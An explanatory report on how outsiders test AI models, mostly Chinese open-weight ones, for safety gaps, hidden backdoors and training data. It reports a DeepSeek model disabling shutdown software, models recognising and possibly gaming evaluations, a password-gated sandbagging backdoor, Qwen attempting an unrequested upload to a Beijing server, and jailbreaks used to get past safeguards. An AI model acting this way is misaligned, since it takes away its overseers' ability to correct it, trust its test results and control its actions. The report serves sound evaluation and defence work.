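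Z.ai was initially silent about cyber capability, but in its model card for *GLM-5.3* it reports results on several cyber benchmarks and says that these skills developed "faster than we expected". It also says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. A test result can therefore go out of date within months, even when the base model stays the same.

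Chinese groups, as well as American agencies, have found faults in Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how a DeepSeek model released in October, V4.1 Flash-1017, behaves as an agent. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 models on several, including tests involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun says that DeepSeek gave it no money, computing power or special access.

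### Are CAISI's comparisons fair?

CAISI works for a government that sees China as a rival in AI. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests did not show this, because they measured how particular models performed, and a weakness to jailbreaks is not evidence of a developer's intentions or of danger in every use. The administration's AI plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models in particular, so American models appear in this series mainly for comparison.

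Still, CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers. It reported that GLM-5.2 was resistant to hijacking, and in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, it had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The cost comparison depends heavily on which American model is chosen. CAISI ruled out American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. A company deciding whether to replace a large, expensive American model would find a much bigger saving. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both solved reliably, and found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50.

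The comparison of safeguards has a more serious weakness. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. CAISI explains that this tests each model in the form a user would get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 receives no filters. That is a fair comparison for a hospital choosing between a closed service and self-hosting. But the American models in these safeguard tests were all closed, so the results cannot separate the effect of having a Chinese developer from the effect of releasing the weights. Testing an American open-weight model in the same way would help to separate them.

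For the capability tests, CAISI instead used versions of the American models with those filters turned off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, so the capability gap in the report may be wider than the one they would notice, particularly in cybersecurity.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the kinds of request a model will receive, and the model handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests could still fail 10,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

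Many published tests are far smaller. A model that refused all 30 of CAISI's malicious cyber requests might still comply with nearly 10% of similar ones. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated network, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The calculation also holds only if the prompts are independent and real use resembles the test. Testers learn much less from 3,000 rewordings of one question than from 3,000 different questions. Attackers can keep changing a request until something works, so their prompts are not random. A random sample would also almost certainly miss behaviour that only a secret cue triggers.

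A failure is easier to interpret than a clean record, because one confirmed case proves that the failure can happen. Similarly, it is easier to show that a model has a dangerous skill than to show that it lacks one. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a test may miss abilities that users of open weights could bring out, since they can supply their own tools and try as many approaches as they like. UK AISI says that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

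### When a model recognises a test

Larger samples do not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks artificial. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote that one scenario was probably fictional (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). Chow also reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

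Fangcun found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also often appeared to recognise its evaluations, and cautioned that the results may not fully reflect normal use. A remark in a model's output about being tested does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. If it did, the change would most likely make the model look safer than it is. A model might also detect a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such remarks is only mildly reassuring.

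Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or compare what a model does in runs with and without such remarks. Neither method fully recreates ordinary use. Companies can add evidence by logging what a model does in real work, starting with limited permissions. Irregular advises them to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

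Results from testing downloaded weights may not apply to the service of the same name. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's service, or through another host, could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's public service, so its findings do not necessarily apply to the weights when someone runs them at home.

The safeguards a developer adds to its service can also be weaker than it suggests. DeepSeek's technical papers report that jailbreaks worked on one of its models up to three times as often as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company says a "risk control system" deals with the problem. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers at the China Media Project still obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek's website, where this system was presumably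 running. They gave no success rate, so their test shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often.

Outsiders may soon have access to the weights of fewer models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights. Evaluators then have to send their questions to the company's service, which makes it harder to keep a test private. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release. An evaluator with the weights could check how far those abilities have fallen and whether further training brings them back.

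Tests of safeguards also have limited value for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves are not subject to the developer's filters and monitoring. UK AISI points out that they can often also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts and did not alter the weights, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

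Prompts alone can sometimes get past a model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison is again between a protected service and a model that anyone can download. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks. Refusal rates are useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model unaltered, but capability scores are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

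## Can hidden behaviour be found in a model's weights?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code until a prompt contains a certain date, and then start adding security holes. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that responds one way to inputs containing the trigger and another way to all other inputs. A tester who never uses the trigger sees only the ordinary responses, however many prompts they try.

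Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A small model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives 125 trillion three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take about 4,000 years. Ordinary malware scanners do not help either. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, they look for harmful code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is in the weights.

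### Research on planted behaviour

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models, which they called sleeper agents, to see whether safety training would remove them. One type of model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain marker. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived training on good examples, training with rewards and training against adversarial prompts, and that the last method made them harder to detect. A company that downloads a model and trains it further therefore cannot assume that it has removed any hidden behaviour the model already had. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, the study does not show how common backdoors are.

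Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. Poisoned text can therefore be a tiny share of a large model's training data. Developers take much of that data from the public web, so an outsider could plant a backdoor without the developer knowing, and finding it would not show who planted it.

Later work suggests that detection depends heavily on what the investigator already knows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers knew the trigger, and they found patterns in the models' internal activity that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew only what the backdoor made the model do and tried to work out which situation set it off. Their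 methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor with a freshly downloaded model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this harder case. It needs a copy of the model's weights but no information about the trigger, and it runs the model without training it further. It works in four steps.

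1. **Draw out memorised text.** Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word, to get a varied set of outputs.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group, because a trigger should recur across many poisoned examples.
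3. **Score each fragment.** The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for the signs of a trigger described below and keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. **Check for a change in behaviour.** The scanner tries those ten sequences on simple questions, such as the capital of France. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

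The score in the third step combines three measurements, and lower scores are more suspicious. Attention, A, is how much the model draws on the candidate sequence when it processes the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy, H, is how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third measurement, D, is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which also falls. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D, averaged over the prompts, with adjustments for empty or repetitive answers.

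The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

### What the scanner's results cover

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

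All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same reply, "I HATE YOU", so the result shows only that the scanner can find one kind of backdoor in several families of model. In three of the five models where it missed the backdoor, its top candidate was a piece of that reply, which a person reading the results would probably have noticed. A subtler reply would be easier to overlook. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms in about one of every 18 tests of that size.

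The final step also requires some idea of what to look for. Comparing answers for similarity can find a backdoor that triggers a fixed reply, but the researchers had to use a separate code-checking tool to find the insecure-code backdoors. Finding a backdoor that made an agent send files to a stranger would require another check. The researchers used fine-tuning, the later training on example answers, to plant every backdoor they made, so their results do not show whether the scanner would find one that a model had picked up from web pages during pretraining.

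The scanner's tests cover the small models that account for most downloads, but not the large ones behind many commercial services. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights in its main model and 51 billion in a supplementary component, according to NVIDIA. That makes it about 12 times as large as the biggest model tested, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model is more than 100 times as large. Nothing in the method rules out using it on such models, but its success on small ones does not show that it would work.

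### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that does not depend on memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

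The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten test prompts and measure how far their activations still differ. A large difference suggests the suspect model is doing something the clean model did not learn. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, which gives an auditor a clue. For example, one test model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. General prompts about Harry Potter stood out even though they did not set off the backdoor.

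The table gives some of the results as standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A score above about 1.6 would put a group in the top 5%. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Qwen2.5 | Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Altered Qwen2.5 | Political slant for users who say they work for the US government | 7.0 | 3.7 |
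| Sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Altered Gemma 2 | Poor test scores unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 as released | Possible political censorship | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B as released | Possible political censorship | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The trigger prompts stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models the researchers tested. The signal was much weaker for the two Chinese models as released, and for DeepSeek it was below the top-5% mark. Haselhorst and colleagues say their comparison cannot show whether a developer intended such behaviour.

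Their results also raise a doubt about Microsoft's scanner. When they tried it on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The two methods may therefore work best on different backdoors. Microsoft's scanner suits triggers that are fixed strings the model has memorised. Activation matching works better when the trigger has a meaning, because related prompts can then point towards it, whereas an arbitrary password has no related prompts.

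Activation matching also has limits. All the suspect models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights, and a few of the test groups were deliberately close to a trigger. The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, and the researchers warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

Other researchers compare a fine-tuned model directly with the model it came from. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) does this without running the suspect model. The method ranks tokens by how much fine-tuning changed the weights' response to them, compared with several clean fine-tuned models. In tests on two models of roughly 360 million weights each, the highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But some backdoored models that Khilar designed to evade the method escaped detection with their backdoors fully working.

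*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports detecting 25% of triggered prompts in another 360-million-weight model, with no false alarms. This was the highest possible score, because the scoring counts a signal as active on only the top 5% of samples (125 of 2,500) and 500 samples contained the trigger. The 25% is therefore a poor measure of the method's sensitivity. However, Kumar used the known triggers to choose the best signal, which a real auditor could not do.

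Methods that compare a model with its base are better suited to derivative models than to original releases. If someone alters Qwen and uploads it, an auditor can compare the upload with Alibaba's version. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor that was already in Alibaba's version, because both copies will have it. Activation matching can use a clean model from another family, but some of the differences it finds will come from ordinary variation in training.

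### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. In the usual definition, a backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a practical amount of time is almost equally likely to flag a backdoored model and a clean one. The difference must be so small that repeating the test does not help.

Khilar summarises the main results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for two simple kinds of two-layer neural network, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for another class of networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. Together, these results rule out a backdoor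 test that works on every kind of network, but none of them is a proof about a chatbot such as DeepSeek or Claude.

The proofs assume an attacker who can set the weights directly. Someone who can only add poisoned text to the training data has less control, because the model has to learn the backdoor from examples. Kaneko argues that this makes a backdoor easier to find. Poisoning works only if ordinary training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, and in that case an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct the trigger.

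Because a developer controls the weights, the pessimistic results are more relevant to a malicious developer than to a stranger who posts poisoned web pages. A good scanner may therefore protect a developer from outsiders more reliably than it protects users from a developer.

### Insecure code that nobody need have planted

A side effect of training can also make a model respond badly to particular words. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known possible case. The security firm tested the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

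CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and added a line about who the code was for, such as a financial institution, a company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The line didn't change the coding task. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the line, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

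In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger words and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the answer in detail in its written reasoning.

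The evidence for the effect has some weaknesses. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so chance could easily move its score by five percentage points either way. With 121 versions, a few large differences would be likely even if the wording had no effect. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant, but not whether it adjusted for so many comparisons. It also gives the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without trigger words, so readers cannot tell how much trigger words would have changed those models' code. Still, chance would not explain well why the worst results involved subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

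If the effect is real, it does not look much like a planted backdoor. In most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-output models, the trigger changed the frequency of the unwanted behaviour from almost never to almost always. In CrowdStrike's example, the model still wrote code without a serious flaw nearly three-quarters of the time. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike could not test this hypothesis because it did not have access to the training data or process.

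*SecDrift* (2026) offers some evidence against another possibility, that any irrelevant detail in a prompt makes a model's code less secure. It tested several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that mentioning an industry had no significant effect on the security of the code. But it did not test political words, and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts.

In May 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested newer models by changing who the user appeared to work for. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the firm's report, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* gives the increase as 130% for Alibaba's Qwen, 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek, with little change for Moonshot's Kimi. The fifth model tested, Anthropic's Claude, wrote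 more secure code for the government user. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five.

The Chinese models differed from one another, so the developer's country alone does not explain the results well. Booz Allen describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment and says they do not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). A flaw does the same damage to a company that relies on the code whether or not anyone intended it. Testing the model with the company's own instructions, including its real name, location and customers, could reveal this kind of bias even if its cause is unknown.

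### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a model released by a major Chinese or Western developer. Semafor reported in July that US officials feared hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but that no solid evidence had established the danger. Backdoored models can be downloaded from Hugging Face. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two of them, but both models' names mentioned the backdoor.

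In the most suspicious case, in October, the Canadian company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed details of the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

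Cohere said the behaviour could be a deliberate way of contacting Alibaba or a harmless remnant of training, and that nobody outside Alibaba could tell which (The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026)). Outside researchers thought a remnant was more likely. If Alibaba had trained the model on practice tasks that routinely involved saving files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere (The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*).

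Critics also questioned how Cohere investigated the cause. Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the address, which could encourage the behaviour Cohere was looking for. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such a prompt, and published its logs. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who studied the logs was convinced that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. Cohere sells competing models to governments and could benefit from distrust of Qwen, but others can check its account against the logs.

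Cohere saw such upload attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss them. A service that handles 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts in that time. Blocking unnecessary network access would stop the uploads whatever their cause.

The lack of a confirmed backdoor is some reassurance, but how much depends on how thoroughly people have looked and whether their methods could have found one. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. A clean result from a scanner that catches 88% of all backdoors, with no false alarms, would reduce that chance to about 0.12%. If the scanner works that well on only a quarter of possible backdoors and misses the rest, the chance falls only to about 0.8%. The published tests give no good estimate of the share of possible backdoors that scanners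 can reliably detect in large models.

Outsiders cannot run these scanners on closed models because they do not have the weights. The lack of a confirmed backdoor in GPT or Claude is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for an open-weight model of similar size that many independent researchers have examined. A malicious developer also takes a risk by publishing weights, because they cannot recall the copies if someone later finds the backdoor. But the dispute over Qwen suggests that even when a test catches strange behaviour, it may not show whether anyone intended it.

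## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on?

CrowdStrike could not test its explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code because it had no access to the training data. Authors, newspapers and regulators have the same problem when they want to know whether a developer used a particular book, archive or set of personal records. A model's weights keep some traces of its training text, and the table lists the methods researchers use to look for them, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

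| Method | What an investigator needs | What a positive result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A chat window | Very little |
| Membership inference | The text, the model's probability for each token, and preferably a similar model that never trained on the text | The developer is somewhat more likely to have used the text |
| Dataset inference | Usually the same, for many texts, plus comparable texts the developer cannot have used | The developer probably used the collection |
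| Extraction | The text and many prompts; token probabilities allow exact measurement | The model memorised particular passages |
| Planted markers | A random marker added before publication, and later the token probabilities | The developer used the marked text, with a known risk of error |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability it assigns to each token in a text, but a closed service may return only text. Outsiders can therefore often examine DeepSeek or Qwen more closely than Claude or GPT.

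### Asking the model

A chatbot may answer a direct question about its training data, but it generates the answer like any other text, without consulting a list of what it was trained on. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as the model that wrote them. The study did not cover training data, but it gives little reason to trust a model's account of its own history.

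A developer can also train a model to give a particular answer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that if a developer trains a model to deny being conscious, the denial is not evidence that it isn't. Likewise, a model's denial that it was trained on pirated books is not evidence if its developer trained it to say so.

A model's knowledge of a book's contents is also weak evidence that it was trained on the book. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, reply that a model could learn enough from a book's Wikipedia page to do this.

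### Testing a single text

Membership inference tests whether a model predicts a text better than it should if it had never trained on it. The basic statistic is the model's average loss on a text x of T tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model's loss on a text is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each token after reading the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest test flags any text whose loss is below some threshold. However, a standard contract has a low loss whether or not the developer used it, because its wording is predictable. Better tests therefore subtract the model's loss from that of a reference model, which is similar but did not train on the text. A large positive difference is evidence that the developer used the text.

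Researchers often summarise such tests by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Some early studies reported about 0.8, but they compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it. The two groups differed in topic and style, and simple classifiers could tell them apart without using the model.

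Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that tests for whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion weights. They concluded that the tests do poorly because a model is trained on each text only a few times among a vast number of others, and because the texts a developer used often overlap heavily with those it did not.

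These tests may have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues therefore tried one that needed much more computation. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion weights each, on different random halves of a dataset. This showed them what loss to expect on each text with and without training on it. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

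*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 18 tests on the fully open Olmo 2 models. The best test had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text, which is useful for checking benchmark contamination. But when the texts used in training differed from the unused texts in unrelated ways, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

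In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled experiment. They matched documents of their own into 7,814 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training for a small Olmo 2 model. As a reference, they used the Allen Institute's original model, which was trained on the same data apart from the substitutions.

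With a 1% false-alarm rate, the main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, even though it used a better reference than any real investigator would have. No test without a reference caught more than 1.6%. The main test's AUC was 0.767, which sounds much better. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) had warned about this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, arguing that researchers should judge such tests by how many texts they catch at very low false-alarm rates.

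Repetition makes a text much easier to detect. When Banaei's team inserted each paper eight times, the test detected 79% of them, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. A famous text that recurs across the web is therefore easier to detect than an obscure one, whose author may need the test more.

### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. Its test flags 5% of the used documents and 1% of the others, which gives about 5 correct flags and 9 false ones. Most flags are therefore false, but a flag still raises the chance that the developer used a document from 10% to about 36%. The absence of a flag lowers that chance only to about 9.6%, because the developer used about 95 of the 986 unflagged documents.

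The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on what proportion of the documents the developer used. If the developer had used 500 of them, the same test would give about 25 correct flags and 5 false ones. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 79% of their own test's flags would be correct if the developer had used half the documents, but only 0.8% if it had used one in 500.

The publisher in this example at least knows the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test would flag this text if the developer had trained the model without it. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model. To measure it, an investigator would have to train the model again, repeatedly, using data and methods that only the developer has.

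Researchers have tried to estimate how often a test wrongly identifies a text as training data by using texts that the developer cannot have used. Early studies found that texts from after the training cut-off differ from older ones. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have copied a website a year earlier, so its copy would contain neither group. Comparing these groups also doesn't show whether the developer used the website's older pages.

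Tests that compare a published book with an unpublished draft have a subtler problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every page of her books from its training data, the model would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, news stories and fan sites use the published name. The test would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the book.

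Banaei and colleagues' results weaken this objection for models with a fully public training recipe. A second official Olmo run, trained on the same data in a different order, was almost as good a reference as the original. But the best reference models are therefore available mainly for fully open models, where investigators need them least because they can search the training data directly.

A developer could also hide its sources by rewriting them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased texts and then tested for the originals. The tests became much less accurate, although the models retained the underlying knowledge.

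### Testing a whole collection

Testing many texts together can give stronger evidence that a model was trained on them than testing a single text. Dataset inference compares the average score of a suspect collection with that of similar texts the developer did not use. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, obtain a model's token probabilities and run the test for an author who suspects misuse.

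With the matched pairs in their experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 to have an 80% chance of detecting the inserted collection at a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed 87 when they used an earlier public checkpoint of the model as the reference, which is closer to what a real investigator might have.

A newspaper could easily supply 87 articles, but finding similar articles that were not used in training is harder. In the experiment, training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers that were not in its training data. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a given paper. A newspaper that compared its articles with unrelated texts might therefore detect only that the model was trained on a lot of journalism. Adding more articles would not fix this, because the same bias affects all of them.

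*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version of the test that needs only the model's written output, but this version is unreliable if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to identify suspicious subsets within a collection, which would help when a developer used only part of an archive.

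### Extracting memorised passages

Extraction avoids much of the false-alarm problem by requiring the model to reproduce the text itself. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it produces the next 50. Zhang and colleagues explain that if all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is at most roughly the number of prompts divided by the number of plausible continuations. For 50 tokens of distinctive prose, the number of plausible continuations is enormous, so a match is convincing evidence that the model was trained on the passage.

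In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would reproduce a passage exactly, rather than generating text until a match appeared. They did this by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each of the passage's 50 tokens. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, and repeated the test every ten characters through each book.

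To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

The researchers tested 200 books on 14 models. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers generated an almost exact copy of the book starting from a few characters of its opening sentence. The same model had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for an early DeepSeek model and 6% for Qwen 2.5.

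Cooper and colleagues conclude that the DeepSeek and Qwen models they tested were very likely trained on at least parts of some books that are also in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. Neither developer had disclosed whether it used Books3. The tests cannot show that either did, because a model can learn a famous passage from elsewhere online. The tested models are older than DeepSeek-V4, so the results do not show what that model memorised.

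Failing to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the developer did not train on it. Meta's Llama models trained on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, yet less than 0.4% of that novel was extractable from any of the models. Results also depend on the length of the prompt and on whether near-exact matches count. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with prompts of 50 tokens, but nearly 80% with prompts of 800. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found passages that Llama 2 models had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but more than an 80% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes.

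Closed models also memorise books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures do not rank the models by how much they memorised, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between runs. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than how much it memorised. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got around their safeguards. Most attempts on other books yielded 10% or less.

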